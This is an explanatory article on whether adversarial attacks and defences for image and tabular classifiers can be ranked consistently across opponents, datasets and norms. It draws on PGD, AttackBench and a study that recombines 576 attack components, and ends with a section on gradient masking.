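# Whether adversarial attacks and defences can be ranked independently of the opponent and the dataset

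## What it means to rank attacks and defences

Adversarial machine learning is the study of how to make machine-learning models fail on purpose and how to build models that resist such attempts. Most of the controlled work concerns image classifiers, which take a picture and return a label. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) showed in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that a change too slight for a person to notice can make a network mislabel an image it had labelled correctly. They called the altered images "adversarial examples". Researchers have since published many attacks (procedures that search for such inputs) and many defences (models or training methods meant to resist them).

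Papers in the field tend to claim that their attack is stronger than earlier ones, or that their defence is the most robust so far. The comparisons behind these claims are often loose. In *AttackBench*, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) point out that papers compare each new attack with its predecessors on different models, with different settings and different amounts of computation. They also found that two implementations of the same attack could give significantly different results. Even with uniform testing, though, there may be no single ranking of attacks or defences.

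### The attacker's problem

A claim of robustness needs a threat model. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) divides the threat model into the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. The goal may be to cause any wrong label (an untargeted attack) or a particular one (a targeted attack). In malware detection, the only error that matters may be classifying a malicious program as harmless.

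Capability mostly means how much the attacker may change the input. For images, the usual limit is a perturbation budget, ε, which caps the size of the change under some norm. The ℓ0 norm counts the features (here, pixel values) that changed, ℓ2 is the straight-line distance between the two images, and ℓ∞ is the largest change to any one feature. If one pixel value rises by 0.3 and another falls by 0.4, the change has size 2 under ℓ0, 0.5 under ℓ2 and 0.4 under ℓ∞. A common ℓ∞ budget is 8/255, which lets the attacker move every value in the image by up to 8 steps on the usual 0-to-255 scale. Budgets have to stay small for the problem to make sense. Carlini and colleagues note that, with pixel values between 0 and 1, an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5 is enough to turn any image solid grey.

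The attack is then a constrained optimisation problem. Given a model f and an input x with d features and correct label y, the attacker looks for a change δ that solves

$$\max_{\delta}\; L(f(x+\delta),\,y)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon,\quad x+\delta\in[0,1]^d.$$

The loss L grows as the model's output moves away from the correct label, and the last condition keeps the perturbed input a valid image. This is the fixed-budget form of the problem. Minimum-norm attacks instead look for the smallest δ that causes a misclassification.

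Both forms lead to the same kind of score. Write d_a(x) for the size of the smallest successful change that attack a finds for x. The attack success rate at budget ε is the share of inputs with d_a(x) ≤ ε, and robust accuracy is what remains:

$$\rho_a(\varepsilon)=1-\mathrm{ASR}_a(\varepsilon)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal D|}\sum_{(x,y)\in\mathcal D}\mathbb I\,[\,d_a(x)>\varepsilon\,].$$

(On this definition an input that the model already gets wrong counts as a success of size zero. Some papers leave such inputs out of the success rate, and then the two numbers no longer add up to one.)

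The subscript a matters because a test reveals only the errors that one attack found, whereas a model is truly robust on an input only if no allowed change causes an error. Measured robust accuracy can therefore overstate the true figure but not understate it. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) stresses that a high score may come from a strong defence or from a weak attack. The score alone is not enough to tell which.

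The same team found that the budget ε alone can reorder defences. They ranked defences with AutoAttack, a fixed group of four attacks run together, and then changed ε from its usual value. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, 17 defences shifted by at least five places under ℓ2. A claim that a defence is the most robust must therefore state the norm and the budget, even when the attack is fixed.

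### Projected gradient descent

The standard attack on the fixed-budget problem is projected gradient descent, or PGD, in the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made popular. Its ancestor is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), the one-step attack of Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. PGD takes many smaller steps instead:

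1. Choose a loss. Cross-entropy, the loss on which most classifiers train, is the usual starting point. Other losses compare the model's score for the correct class with its best score for a wrong one.
2. Choose a starting point, normally a random one within distance ε of the original input.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which gives the direction in which each feature should move to raise the loss.
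4. Take a step of size α in the steepest direction under the chosen norm. For ℓ∞ this means moving every feature by exactly α, up or down according to the sign of its gradient.
5. Project back: pull any feature that has strayed more than ε from its original value to the edge of the budget, and keep it in the valid range.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 for N rounds. Optionally, start the whole thing again from other random points and keep the best result.

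For ℓ∞, one round is

$$x_{t+1}=\Pi\big(x_t+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_{x}L(f(x_t),y))\big),$$

where Π is the projection of step 5. The user has picked the loss, the step size, the number of steps and the number of random starts, and these choices move the score. Mądry and colleagues measured 50.0% robust accuracy for one CIFAR-10 network under 7 steps of PGD and 45.8% under 20. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, their network fell from 93.2% under 40 steps and one start to 89.3% under 100 steps and 20 starts. In each pair the network and the budget are the same, and only the attacker's effort differs.

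Carlini and colleagues warn that an attack's settings can change its success rate by orders of magnitude, and they recommend checking that doubling the number of steps no longer improves the attack. Full-access attacks with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet (a much larger collection of photographs) generally converge within 100 or 1,000 steps, though Carlini and colleagues cite a case that took a million.

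Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would do significantly better than PGD, which they called a "universal" first-order adversary. They based this on running PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The runs ended at many distinct maxima that were far apart but had very similar loss values. If the conjecture held for every model, PGD would always rank at or near the top among gradient-based attacks.

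They conceded that isolated higher maxima might exist, and they had tested only networks trained in the ordinary way or by their own method, none of which was designed to make gradients hard for an attacker to use. Carlini and colleagues' 2019 guidelines, which Mądry co-authored, state that there is "no universally strongest attack" because each attack makes assumptions about the model that a defence can violate.

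### What the attacker knows

PGD as described needs the model's gradients, so it requires full ("white-box") access to the model. An attacker without that access has two main options.

The first uses a surrogate, a model that the attacker owns. The attacker builds adversarial examples on the surrogate and submits them to the target, relying on transferability, the tendency of examples that fool one model to fool others. Szegedy and colleagues tested this between six small digit classifiers and found that examples built on one caused error rates from 2% to 87.1% on another, depending on the pair. The surrogate does not have to be trained on the target's training data. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016), the attacker generates inputs, has the target label them, and trains the surrogate on the labelled inputs. The follow-up, *Transferability in Machine Learning*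 (2016), reports misclassification rates of 96.19% on a commercial Amazon classifier and 88.94% on a Google one, using 800 such queries.

The second route is to query the target directly, without a surrogate, and use the scores or labels it returns to work out which changes help. Carlini and colleagues say it is not unusual for this to take more than 100,000 queries.

Changing only the attacker's access to the network can reverse the order of two attacks. With full access to their CIFAR-10 network, Mądry and colleagues reduced its accuracy to 46.8% with an attack labelled CW (PGD on a loss proposed by Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner) and to 56.1% with the one-step FGSM. When they instead built both attacks on an independently trained copy and transferred the adversarial examples to the original network, its accuracy was 67.0% under FGSM and 78.7% under CW, so FGSM was the stronger attack.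 This result comes from one network on one dataset, so it doesn't show how common such reversals are.

It also matters whether the attacker knows the defence. A static attack is fixed before its user sees the defence. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one constructed after the defence is completely specified and restricted only by the threat model. Against a randomised defence, for instance, an adaptive attacker may average gradients over several runs (expectation over transformation, or EOT).

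In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) attacked thirteen published defences and reduced the accuracy of each to substantially below what had been claimed. Nearly all of these defences had already faced attacks described as adaptive. No single strategy would have worked against all thirteen, which complicates ranking because the label "adaptive attack" covers a different procedure for each defence.

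One defence will come up constantly: adversarial training, which generates adversarial examples during training and fits the model to them. Mądry and colleagues write it as a minimisation wrapped around the attacker's maximisation,

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb E_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon}L(f_\theta(x+\delta),y)\Big],$$

with θ for the model's parameters. In practice an attack such as PGD stands in for the inner maximum. A model trained this way thus has a particular attack, with a particular norm, budget and step count, built into its making.

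### From a table to an order

The results of a comparison can be put in one table per dataset, with defences as rows, attacks as columns and robust accuracy in the cells. All results are for the same threat model. The table below is an invented example, in percent, with two summary columns added.

| Defence | Attack A1 | Attack A2 | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D1 | 70 | 45 | 57.5 | 45 |
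| D2 | 55 | 52 | 53.5 | 52 |
| D3 | 50 | 60 | 55 | 50 |

Which defence is best depends on the criterion. D1 is best against attack A1, and D3 is best against A2. D1 has the highest average score. D2 has the best worst case, meaning the lowest score in its row, although it comes first against neither attack. No defence is dominant, which would require being best in every column. The strongest attack likewise depends on the defence, since A1 is stronger against D3 and A2 is stronger against D1 and D2.

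Carlini and colleagues criticise reports that one defence is better against attack X and another against attack Y. They recommend comparing defences by their worst case, which suits security because a real attacker will use whatever works. The worst case should be computed for each input, so that an input counts as safe only if every attack fails on it. The table above doesn't show how many inputs meet that standard. D2 fails on 45% of inputs under A1 and 48% under A2, so the share that survives both could be anywhere from 7%, if the failures don't overlap, to 52%, if they overlap as much as possible. The range is 15% to 45% for D1 and 10% to 50% for D3, so the per-input ranking could differ from the one in the last column. Carlini and colleagues do say that in practice the strongest single attack often comes very close to the per-input figure. Either way, the minimum covers only the attacks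 that somebody ran, and a new attack could lower any defence's score.

Averages have a different weakness. If we add a near-copy of A2 as a third column, with the same scores, the averages become 53.3, 53 and 56.7. D3 now leads, although we have learned nothing new about any defence. The worst-case scores do not change. An average is reasonable when the columns represent opponents in roughly the proportions one expects to meet, but researchers seldom know those proportions. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) describes a contest that used totals of this sort. The organisers ran every submitted attack against every submitted defence. They scored defences by the number of images classified correctly and attacks by the number of times they fooled a defence, so each team's place depended partly on who else had entered.

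A defence that dominates, meaning it beats every other defence under every attack, ranks first whichever attack is used. This does happen. In a CIFAR-10 table from *Beware the Black-Box* (2020), which gives accuracies relative to an undefended model, a configuration called BUZz-8 beats nine others under all twelve attacks. But it loses about 17 points of accuracy on unaltered images, while another configuration, ADP, loses none, so BUZz-8 no longer dominates if accuracy on unaltered images also counts.

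Published results also contain ranking reversals like those in the invented table. In *RobustBlack* (2024), the model that best withstood AutoAttack, with a 25.48% attack success rate, did worse than the other top models against attacks that lacked full access to the target. It combined a robust model with a standard one, and the surrogate models used to craft such attacks often resemble standard models.

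A defence's rank can differ between two datasets' leaderboards simply because the leaderboards list different defences, so only defences listed on both can show whether the order has changed. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) lists a defence by Wang as fifth on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard and first on the one for CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with a hundred classes. Another defence, by Cui, is ninth on CIFAR-10 and fourth on CIFAR-100. Wang's defence is ahead of Cui's on both leaderboards, and the CIFAR-10 leader has no CIFAR-100 entry.

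Rank correlation measures the agreement between two orders on a scale from −1 (exact reversal) to 1 (identical). It can also compare the orders given by two columns of one table. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) reports a rank correlation of 0.64 between two robustness tests on a large collection of image models, which is fair agreement but means many models could swap places between the tests. Nearly all the models scored close to zero under one of the tests, AutoAttack, so some of the swaps may reflect very small differences in score.

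This raises two questions. The first is whether any ranking of attacks or of defences stays the same when the opponent and dataset change, and under which of the criteria above. The second is whether a loss, step size or step count tuned against one defence still works against the next, since this affects the results in each cell. Carlini and colleagues expect problems with reusing these settings, because people chose the existing defaults by testing on existing defences. If they are right, a column headed "PGD" may contain results from a well-tuned attack in one row and a badly tuned one in the next.

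## The parts of an attack, tested across models, datasets and norms

Two attacks with different names may differ in only one component. PGD, for example, is the older basic iterative method (BIM) with a random starting point added. If PGD outranks BIM on some model, the random start explains the difference, but it may not help elsewhere. In *The Space of Adversarial Strategies*, Sheatsley, Pauley and colleagues (2022) examined whether the main components of eight published attacks help everywhere or only in some settings. They recombined the components into 576 attacks and ranked all of them on seven datasets.

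### Surface and traveler

In this scheme, every attack has a surface, which turns the model's gradients into a direction of change, and a traveler, which determines where the search starts and how it moves.

The first component of a surface is the loss, for which Sheatsley and colleagues used four options: cross-entropy, the Carlini-Wagner loss, the difference of logits ratio (DLR), and no loss, where the attack works directly on the model's score for the correct class. The Carlini-Wagner and DLR losses both use the gap between the correct class's score and the highest score of any wrong class. Carlini-Wagner adds a penalty for the size of the change to the input, while DLR divides the gap by the difference between the highest and third-highest scores.

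The attack may then leave the gradient as it is or reweight the features with one of two saliency maps. The map from the Jacobian-based saliency map approach (JSMA) keeps only features that move the scores of the correct class and the wrong classes in opposite directions. The map from the DeepFool attack estimates the shortest way across the nearest boundary between two classes. Both maps need the model's full Jacobian, which is the derivative of every class's score with respect to every feature, so the computation grows with the number of features times the number of classes.

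The last part is the norm, which determines the shape of each step. Suppose the gradient for three features is (0.5, −2, 1). An ℓ∞ step keeps only the signs and moves all three features by the same amount, giving (1, −1, 1). An ℓ2 step keeps the proportions and scales the step to length one, giving roughly (0.22, −0.87, 0.44). An ℓ0 step moves only the feature with the largest gradient in absolute value, giving (0, −1, 0). The norm of the steps need not match the norm of the budget, so an attack that takes ℓ∞ steps can compete under an ℓ2 budget.

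The traveler has two switches and an optimiser. One switch is the random start. The other is a change of variables, which the attack of Carlini and Wagner (CW) introduced. Instead of searching for δ directly, the attack searches for a w such that

$$x+\delta=\tfrac12\big(\tanh(w)+1\big).$$

The right-hand side always lies between 0 and 1, so the attack never has to clip features back into the valid range. The attack can use any of four optimisers. One takes plain gradient steps. Adam adapts the step size for each feature. AutoAttack's optimiser adds momentum and adjusts the step size to the progress so far. The optimiser from the FAB attack pulls the input back towards the original once the model misclassifies it.

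Four losses, three saliency maps and three norms make 36 surfaces. Two switches and four optimisers make 16 travelers. Any surface works with any traveler, hence 576 attacks, of which eight correspond to published ones:

| Attack | Loss | Saliency map | Steps | Random start | Change of variables | Optimiser |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIM | cross-entropy | none | ℓ∞ | no | no | plain |
| PGD | cross-entropy | none | ℓ∞ | yes | no | plain |
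| APGD-CE | cross-entropy | none | ℓ∞ | yes | no | momentum |
| APGD-DLR | DLR | none | ℓ∞ | yes | no | momentum |
| CW | Carlini-Wagner | none | ℓ2 | no | yes | Adam |
| DeepFool | none | DeepFool | ℓ2 | no | no | plain |
| FAB | none | DeepFool | ℓ2 | no | no | backward step |
| JSMA | none | Jacobian | ℓ0 | no | no | plain |

Some of these attacks are simplified. The published CW attack searches for the best weighting of misclassification against the size of the change. Sheatsley and colleagues fixed that weight at 1, because the search would have made CW too slow to compare with the other attacks when they took computing time into account. Their rank for CW therefore applies to a faster attack built from the same parts.

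### A yardstick for 576 attacks

A common way to grade an attack is by the budget it needs to push the model's accuracy below some threshold. Sheatsley and colleagues first did this on MNIST with a threshold of 1%, comparing the 192 attacks that share each type of step. For each type, the best attack was a new combination. It needed 41% less budget than JSMA with ℓ0 steps, half the budget of CW with ℓ2 steps, and only 8% less than APGD-DLR with ℓ∞ steps. Among the ℓ∞ attacks, APGD-DLR ranked 17th and PGD ranked 49th.

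DeepFool and FAB both made accuracy collapse at a tiny budget, more steeply than CW did, but they counted as failures under the threshold because neither got accuracy below 1%.

The team therefore switched to a measure that uses every budget. Write A_a(b) for the model's accuracy under attack a when the attacker may spend at most b. The Pareto Ensemble Attack (PEA) is an imaginary attacker who, at each budget, uses whichever of the 576 attacks does the most damage there. Its accuracy curve is the lower edge of all the others:

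$$A_{\mathrm{PEA}}(b)=\min_{a}A_a(b).$$

An attack's score is the area between its own curve and that edge,

$$\int \big(A_a(b)-A_{\mathrm{PEA}}(b)\big)\,db,$$

and smaller is better. An attack that is unbeatable at small budgets and feeble at large ones can score worse than an attack that is never the best but always close. Sheatsley and colleagues chose this deliberately, to separate attacks that always do well from those that sometimes do. The PEA is also only as strong as its members, so a small area says that an attack is near the best of these 576 and nothing about attacks outside the pool.

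The budget can include computing time as well as the size of the change:

$$B=\|\delta\|_p+\theta\,T,$$

where T is the time the attack took and θ is the weight on it. With θ = 0 time is free, which is the usual assumption in the field. The team raised θ in steps of 0.1 up to 2, where time weighs twice as much as the size of the change. This matters most for attacks that need the full Jacobian.

They gave every attack full access to the model and up to 1,000 steps, and ran it ten times. Four of the datasets are small tables of features: phishing websites (48 features), the network traffic datasets NSL-KDD (41) and UNSW-NB15 (48), and MalMem (58), which describes the memory contents of malicious and harmless programs. The other three contain images: MNIST (784 pixels per image), Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing in the same format) and CIFAR-10 (3,072 values per image). For each dataset,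 they attacked an ordinary network and one adversarially trained with PGD.

None of the 576 attacks did the most damage at every budget. The team concluded that an ensemble of attacks describes the optimal attacker better than any single attack does.

### Where the order held and where it broke

Even if no attack is best in every setting, the ranking of attacks might stay roughly the same from one setting to the next. Sheatsley and colleagues tested this by using Spearman's rank correlation to compare rankings between norms, between datasets, and between ordinary and adversarially trained models.

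Rankings carried over fairly well within a norm but poorly between norms, and worst between ℓ0 and ℓ∞. The random start helps explain this because it changes every feature slightly, which uses little of an ℓ∞ budget but most of an ℓ0 budget before the attack takes its first step.

Penalising attacks for the time they took affected the rankings differently under each norm. Under ℓ∞, the attacks that did well when time was ignored also did well at θ = 2. Under ℓ2, agreement fell gradually as θ rose. Under ℓ0, giving time any weight produced a ranking that agreed poorly with the usual one.

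The attack rankings on CIFAR-10 did not match those on any other dataset under any norm. Among the other six datasets, rankings carried over well under ℓ0 and moderately under ℓ2. Some of the ℓ0 agreement may arise only because an attack that alters every feature will rank near the bottom under ℓ0 on any dataset. Under ℓ∞, agreement depended on the kind of data. The ranking on MNIST carried over almost perfectly to Fashion-MNIST, as did the ranking on NSL-KDD to UNSW-NB15. Rankings on the phishing and malware data carried over somewhat better to the other non-image data than to images.

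Sheatsley and colleagues attribute CIFAR-10's isolation to its dimensionality, since it has about four times as many features as the next largest datasets. That may be right, but they did not test dimensionality separately, and CIFAR-10 differed from the other datasets in other ways too. Its network had about a dozen convolutional layers, compared with two for MNIST. It trained for 300 epochs (passes through the data), compared with 20 for MNIST, and used a different optimiser. Its adversarial training lasted 3 epochs, compared with 30 for MNIST. Any of these differences could change how the attacks rank. One could test the explanation by shrinking the CIFAR-10 images to MNIST's size, keeping the network and training the same, and checking whether the rankings move closer together.

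Adversarial training produced the largest change in the rankings. On MNIST, under ℓ2 and with no weight given to time, the ten best attacks on the ordinary model had a median rank of 445th out of 576 on the adversarially trained one. That is worse than ten attacks drawn at random, which would have a median rank of around 288th. Sheatsley and colleagues give this as an example of a large effect, so it is not necessarily typical, but they found substantial reordering under ℓ2 in general, especially on MalMem, MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. Giving more weight to time made the rankings of ordinary and robust models more alike under ℓ2 and less alike under ℓ0.

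### Which ingredients help, and when

The team used the same runs to test 1,690 hypotheses, each comparing two options for the same part of an attack under some condition, such as "cross-entropy is better than the Carlini-Wagner loss when the dataset is Phishing". For each hypothesis, they compared the areas of attacks in pairs with a Wilcoxon signed-rank test and reported an effect size, the share of pairs in which the first option gave the smaller area. An effect size of 50% means that neither option gave the smaller area more often than the other.

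On ordinary models, 1,536 of the hypotheses passed a strict significance threshold of 0.01 divided by the number of tests. With so many attacks in each comparison, even slight preferences reach significance, so the effect sizes and the counts are more informative than the p-values.

The change of variables lost all 86 of its significant tests. Results for every other component depended on context to some degree. Adam won half of the 503 significant tests that compared it with other optimisers, and plain gradient steps won a third. The random start helped in 51 of 83 tests, and leaving out the saliency map was better in 131 of 187. Using no loss won 224 of 472 tests, more than cross-entropy with 161 or Carlini-Wagner with 87, although cross-entropy is the usual starting point. Under an ℓ2 budget, ℓ∞ steps beat ℓ2 steps in 21 of 42 tests, so matching the step to the budget was better only half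 the time.

The team then repeated the tests on the adversarially trained models. The effect size changed by 10 points or more for 334 of the 1,690 hypotheses. The largest change was on CIFAR-10, where cross-entropy beat DLR in 96% of pairs, 45 points more than on the ordinary model. On the malware data, attacks without a random start beat attacks with one in 90% of pairs, a rise of 35 points. Sheatsley and colleagues suggest that cross-entropy gained because the robust models had trained on that loss, against PGD attacks that also used it. This is plausible, but they did not adversarially train a model on another loss to check whether attacks using that loss would then do better.

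Whole rankings turned over even though four-fifths of the preferences hardly moved. The team attributes this to the ingredients that did change, which matter a great deal. The effect size also hides some movement, because it measures how often an option wins but not by how much. And each test pools many attacks that share an ingredient, while the rank of any one attack depends on its particular combination of ingredients.

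### AttackBench and its leaders

The results of Cinà and colleagues look quite different. Their benchmark, AttackBench, covers 102 implementations of 20 published attacks, taken from six software libraries and the original code. It tests them on nine image classifiers, five on CIFAR-10 and four on ImageNet. One model on each dataset is undefended.

AttackBench limits every attack to 2,000 queries per input, including both forward passes (computing the model's output) and backward passes (computing a gradient). A wrapper around the model counts the queries. Once an attack reaches the limit, the wrapper returns the correct label and a zero gradient, so the attack can finish without making further progress. The wrapper also records the best adversarial example found, because some implementations return the last one even when an earlier one was better.

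Minimum-norm attacks fit this design directly because they look for the smallest successful change. For fixed-budget attacks such as PGD, Cinà and colleagues add a search over the budget, ε. They halve ε after a success and double it after a failure until they have bracketed the smallest budget that works, then narrow the bracket by bisection. The ten runs of this search share the 2,000 queries.

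The score resembles Sheatsley's area. As before, ρ_a(ε) is the robust accuracy under attack a at budget ε, and ρ is the accuracy on unaltered inputs. The reference is a combined attack, a*, which takes for each input the smallest successful change that any of the attacks found. Let ε₀ be the budget at which this combined attack brings accuracy to zero. The area under an attack's curve is

$$\mathrm{AUREC}_a=\int_0^{\varepsilon_0}\rho_a(\varepsilon)\,d\varepsilon,$$

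and its local optimality on one model is

$$\mathrm{LO}_a=\frac{\rho\,\varepsilon_0-\mathrm{AUREC}_a}{\rho\,\varepsilon_0-\mathrm{AUREC}_{a^*}}.$$

The product ρε₀ is the area under the curve of an attack that achieves nothing. Take a model with 90% accuracy and ε₀ = 10, so that this area is 9. If the area under the combined attack's curve is 2 and the area under some attack's curve is 2.7, that attack's local optimality is 6.3/7, or 90%. Global optimality is the plain average over M models:

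$$\mathrm{GO}_a=\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}\mathrm{LO}_{a,m}.$$

The combined attack is a harder standard than the PEA. The PEA picks one attack for each budget and applies it to all inputs, whereas a* may pick a different attack for every input. To score 100%, an attack has to find the smallest known change for every input on every model. None does, but a few come close. AttackBench also includes the ℓ1 norm, the sum of the absolute changes to all features. The leaders on each dataset, with their global optimality in percent, are:

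| Norm | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | σ-zero, 98.4 | σ-zero, 99.8 |
| ℓ1 | PDPGD, 93.2 | APGD, 98.0 |
| ℓ2 | DDN and APGD, 92.9 each | DDN, 98.6 |
| ℓ∞ | APGDt, 97.6 | APGDt, 99.2 |

APGDt runs APGD towards several wrong classes in turn and keeps the best result. σ-zero was designed for ℓ0. DDN chooses the direction of the change separately from its size, and PDPGD is a minimum-norm attack with versions for all four norms. Under ℓ1, where the leader changes, PDPGD still comes second on ImageNet with 97.3%. A follow-up paper, *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025), names σ-zero, DDN, PDPGD and APGD as the attacks that consistently outperform the rest on both datasets.

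That agreement between the two datasets comes with a qualification. To save computation, Cinà and colleagues left out of the ImageNet runs some implementations that had done poorly on CIFAR-10, which reduced 102 to 35. An attack that fails on CIFAR-10 and shines on ImageNet would therefore have had no chance to show it. The smaller field may also make the combined attack weaker, which would raise everyone's score on ImageNet a little. (Members of the team also helped create σ-zero and DDN. They have published the benchmark's code, so others can check the result.)

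An attack can also keep its rank while its success rate changes greatly. VFGA, an ℓ0 attack that stops early and needs few queries, came third among the ℓ0 attacks on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. With no limit on how much it could change the input, it succeeded on 94.4% of inputs on CIFAR-10 but 63.6% on ImageNet. Anyone who chose it for its speed and its CIFAR-10 rank would have missed adversarial examples for over a third of the ImageNet inputs.

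### What the average hides

Global optimality averages over models, so an attack can lead without being best on any particular one. The scores that Cinà and colleagues give for single models show how much variation lies underneath. These are local optimality scores for five ℓ2 attacks on the CIFAR-10 models, in percent, with the average of each row:

| Attack | Undefended | Zhang | Stutz | Xiao | Wang | Average |
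|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDN | 98.0 | 88.7 | 97.9 | 83.2 | 96.6 | 92.9 |
| APGD | 97.9 | 81.1 | 96.6 | 92.8 | 96.0 | 92.9 |
| APGDt | 98.9 | 78.6 | 92.0 | 93.9 | 97.5 | 92.2 |
| ALMA | 98.9 | 82.8 | 62.5 | 37.6 | 98.4 | 76.0 |
| FAB | 96.9 | 86.1 | 97.4 | 1.2 | 95.6 | 75.4 |

DDN and APGD have the same average, but DDN is 7.6 points ahead on Zhang's model, which has a certified defence, and 9.6 points behind on Xiao's, whose defence disrupts gradients. ALMA leads on Wang's adversarially trained model and ties for the lead on the undefended one, but falls far behind on the models of Stutz and Xiao. FAB is within a few points of the best attack on every model except Xiao's, so a paper that tested only those four could reasonably have recommended it. On Xiao's model it is nearly worthless, because although it fooled the model on 98.2% of inputs, it did so only with changes much larger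 than necessary.

If each attack were judged by its worst model instead of its average, DDN would still lead this group, at 83.2%. Under ℓ0, σ-zero did better and came first on all nine models, although it had only five other implementations to beat. Under ℓ∞, some version of APGD or APGDt came first on the four defended CIFAR-10 models and on all four ImageNet models.

The four ImageNet models, one ordinary network and three adversarially trained ones, can also be compared with the 445th-place result. σ-zero under ℓ0, DDN under ℓ2 and APGDt under ℓ∞ led on all four models, so adversarial training does not always change which attack leads. It did under ℓ1, where PDPGD led on the ordinary network and APGD led on the three adversarially trained ones.

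### One attack, several implementations

AttackBench shows that an attack's name often doesn't identify a single procedure. On ImageNet under ℓ∞, the AdvLib library's version of APGD reached a global optimality of 97%, while the original code reached 39.1%. Under ℓ2, the scores were 95.9% and 36.2%. Cinà and colleagues found that the original code uses cross-entropy loss by default, while AdvLib uses DLR. This difference probably explains the gap, but they report no runs with the losses swapped that would confirm it.

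The gap between the two implementations also depends on the model and dataset attacked. On CIFAR-10 under ℓ2, the original code did better than AdvLib on four of the five models, by as much as 10.5 points on Zhang's. AdvLib was ahead only on Xiao's, with 95.8% against 92.8%. Anyone choosing by the CIFAR-10 results would have picked the original code, which does badly on ImageNet.

A third version of APGD, from the ART library, scored 26% on CIFAR-10 under ℓ1, against 90.9% for the original. ART starts the attack from five random points by default, while the original starts from one. More starts normally make an attack stronger, but here they used up the shared query limit before the search had reached small budgets, so the attack reported larger changes than necessary. Without the limit, ART's version might do much better. Even with the limit, it scored 95.7% on Stutz's model under ℓ2, close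 to the original's 96.6%.

Other differences come from inefficiency or error. Some versions of FAB and CW compute two gradients separately where one combined pass would do, which doubles the computation in each backward step. One version of DeepFool crashes on certain labels, and the original code of another attack crashes if any of its starting points fails to fool the model. In the follow-up, Cinà and colleagues warn against relying on ready-made attacks without checking them, because seemingly minor details can change how robust a model appears.

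### How both results can hold

Sheatsley and colleagues conclude that an attack's performance is "highly contextual", while Cinà and colleagues find a handful of attacks that rank near the top in almost every setting they test. Much of the apparent conflict arises because the two studies tested different settings.

The two studies are consistent on norms. Sheatsley and colleagues found that rankings carry over best within a single norm, and AttackBench ranks attacks separately under each norm. AttackBench's figures also show that an attack can rank high under one norm and low under another. PDPGD leads under ℓ1 on CIFAR-10 with 93.2% and comes last of the six under ℓ0 with 39.3%.

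The two teams also used very different ranges of data. CIFAR-10 and ImageNet both contain colour photographs, and the ImageNet runs excluded the attacks most likely to upset the order. Sheatsley's datasets run from 41 features of network traffic to 3,072 pixel values, and within that range the rankings under ℓ∞ agreed almost perfectly between similar datasets. A leader that keeps its place between two sets of photographs fits that pattern. (Properties of a dataset other than its subject matter can also move the scores.)

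The pools of attacks also differ. Most of Sheatsley's 576 attacks are combinations that nobody had reason to propose, and a rank correlation counts them all, whereas AttackBench's main result concerns the top few of 20 published methods. This can't explain the fall from the top ten to 445th place, since those ten were the best of the whole pool on one model. But picking the ten best of 576 on a single model favours attacks that happen to suit that model. Published attacks have usually had to work on several models before being adopted, often including adversarially trained ones, so one would expect them to perform more consistently across models.

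The difference in pools also affects what each team can conclude about an attack's components. A component that helps the average combination may not be part of the best one. In Sheatsley's tests, Adam was the best optimiser more often than any other, and the momentum optimiser from AutoAttack won only 16% of the comparisons. AttackBench's leading attacks rarely use Adam or momentum. Nearly all of them normalise the gradient, and none of those ranked first uses a fixed step size.

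Averaging over models also accounts for part of the stability. Sheatsley's study ranks attacks separately for each dataset and kind of training, so a reversal between an ordinary and a robust model is visible. AttackBench combines the results into a single number, so ALMA's fall from 98.9% to 37.6% appears only as a mediocre average. That average is a sensible guide for someone who has to choose an attack before seeing the defence, but a poor one for someone who already knows that the defence disrupts gradients.

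AttackBench runs nearly every attack at its default settings. CW is an exception, because its usual number of steps would have exceeded the query limit. The ranking therefore reflects how attacks perform without tuning, and tuning each one for each model could change the order. The two versions of APGD suggest that a single setting can change a score by more than 50 points.

Neither team tested AttackBench's top-ranked attacks outside image classification. Sheatsley's pool included APGD but not targeted APGD, σ-zero, DDN or PDPGD. Cinà and colleagues list malware among the areas for future work. It remains unknown whether those attacks would also rank highest on malware or network traffic.

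## How gradients, loss functions and randomness favour different attacks

The FAB attack did badly in AttackBench on Xiao's model, whose defence disrupts gradients. FAB, like PGD, relies almost entirely on gradients to find adversarial examples. A defence can stop such an attack by disrupting the gradients without removing the adversarial examples, which a different attack may still find. Researchers call this gradient masking, or obfuscated gradients.

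Gradient-based attacks fail for three main reasons. The loss can go flat, so its gradient vanishes. A step of the defence can lack a useful derivative. The defence can also use random numbers, so the gradient changes between runs. Attackers can work around each problem, but a workaround for a problem the defence doesn't have can make the attack slower or weaker.

### When the loss goes flat

A classifier computes a score z_i for every class and converts the scores into probabilities p_i. Cross-entropy is the negative logarithm of the correct class's probability, and its gradient with respect to the input is

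$$\nabla_x L_{\mathrm{CE}}=\sum_{i\neq y}p_i\,\nabla_x(z_i-z_y).$$

Every term in the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is multiplied by the probability of a wrong class. If a model with two classes gives them scores of 20 and 0, the wrong class has a probability of about 2 × 10⁻⁹. The gradient is tiny, but PGD under ℓ∞ uses only its sign and can still move. Multiplying the model's scores by 10 doesn't change its prediction for any input, but it lowers the probability of the wrong class to about 10⁻⁸⁷, which is smaller than any positive number that single-precision arithmetic can represent. The computer rounds the gradient to zero and PGD stays where it started, although the model is no harder to fool than before.

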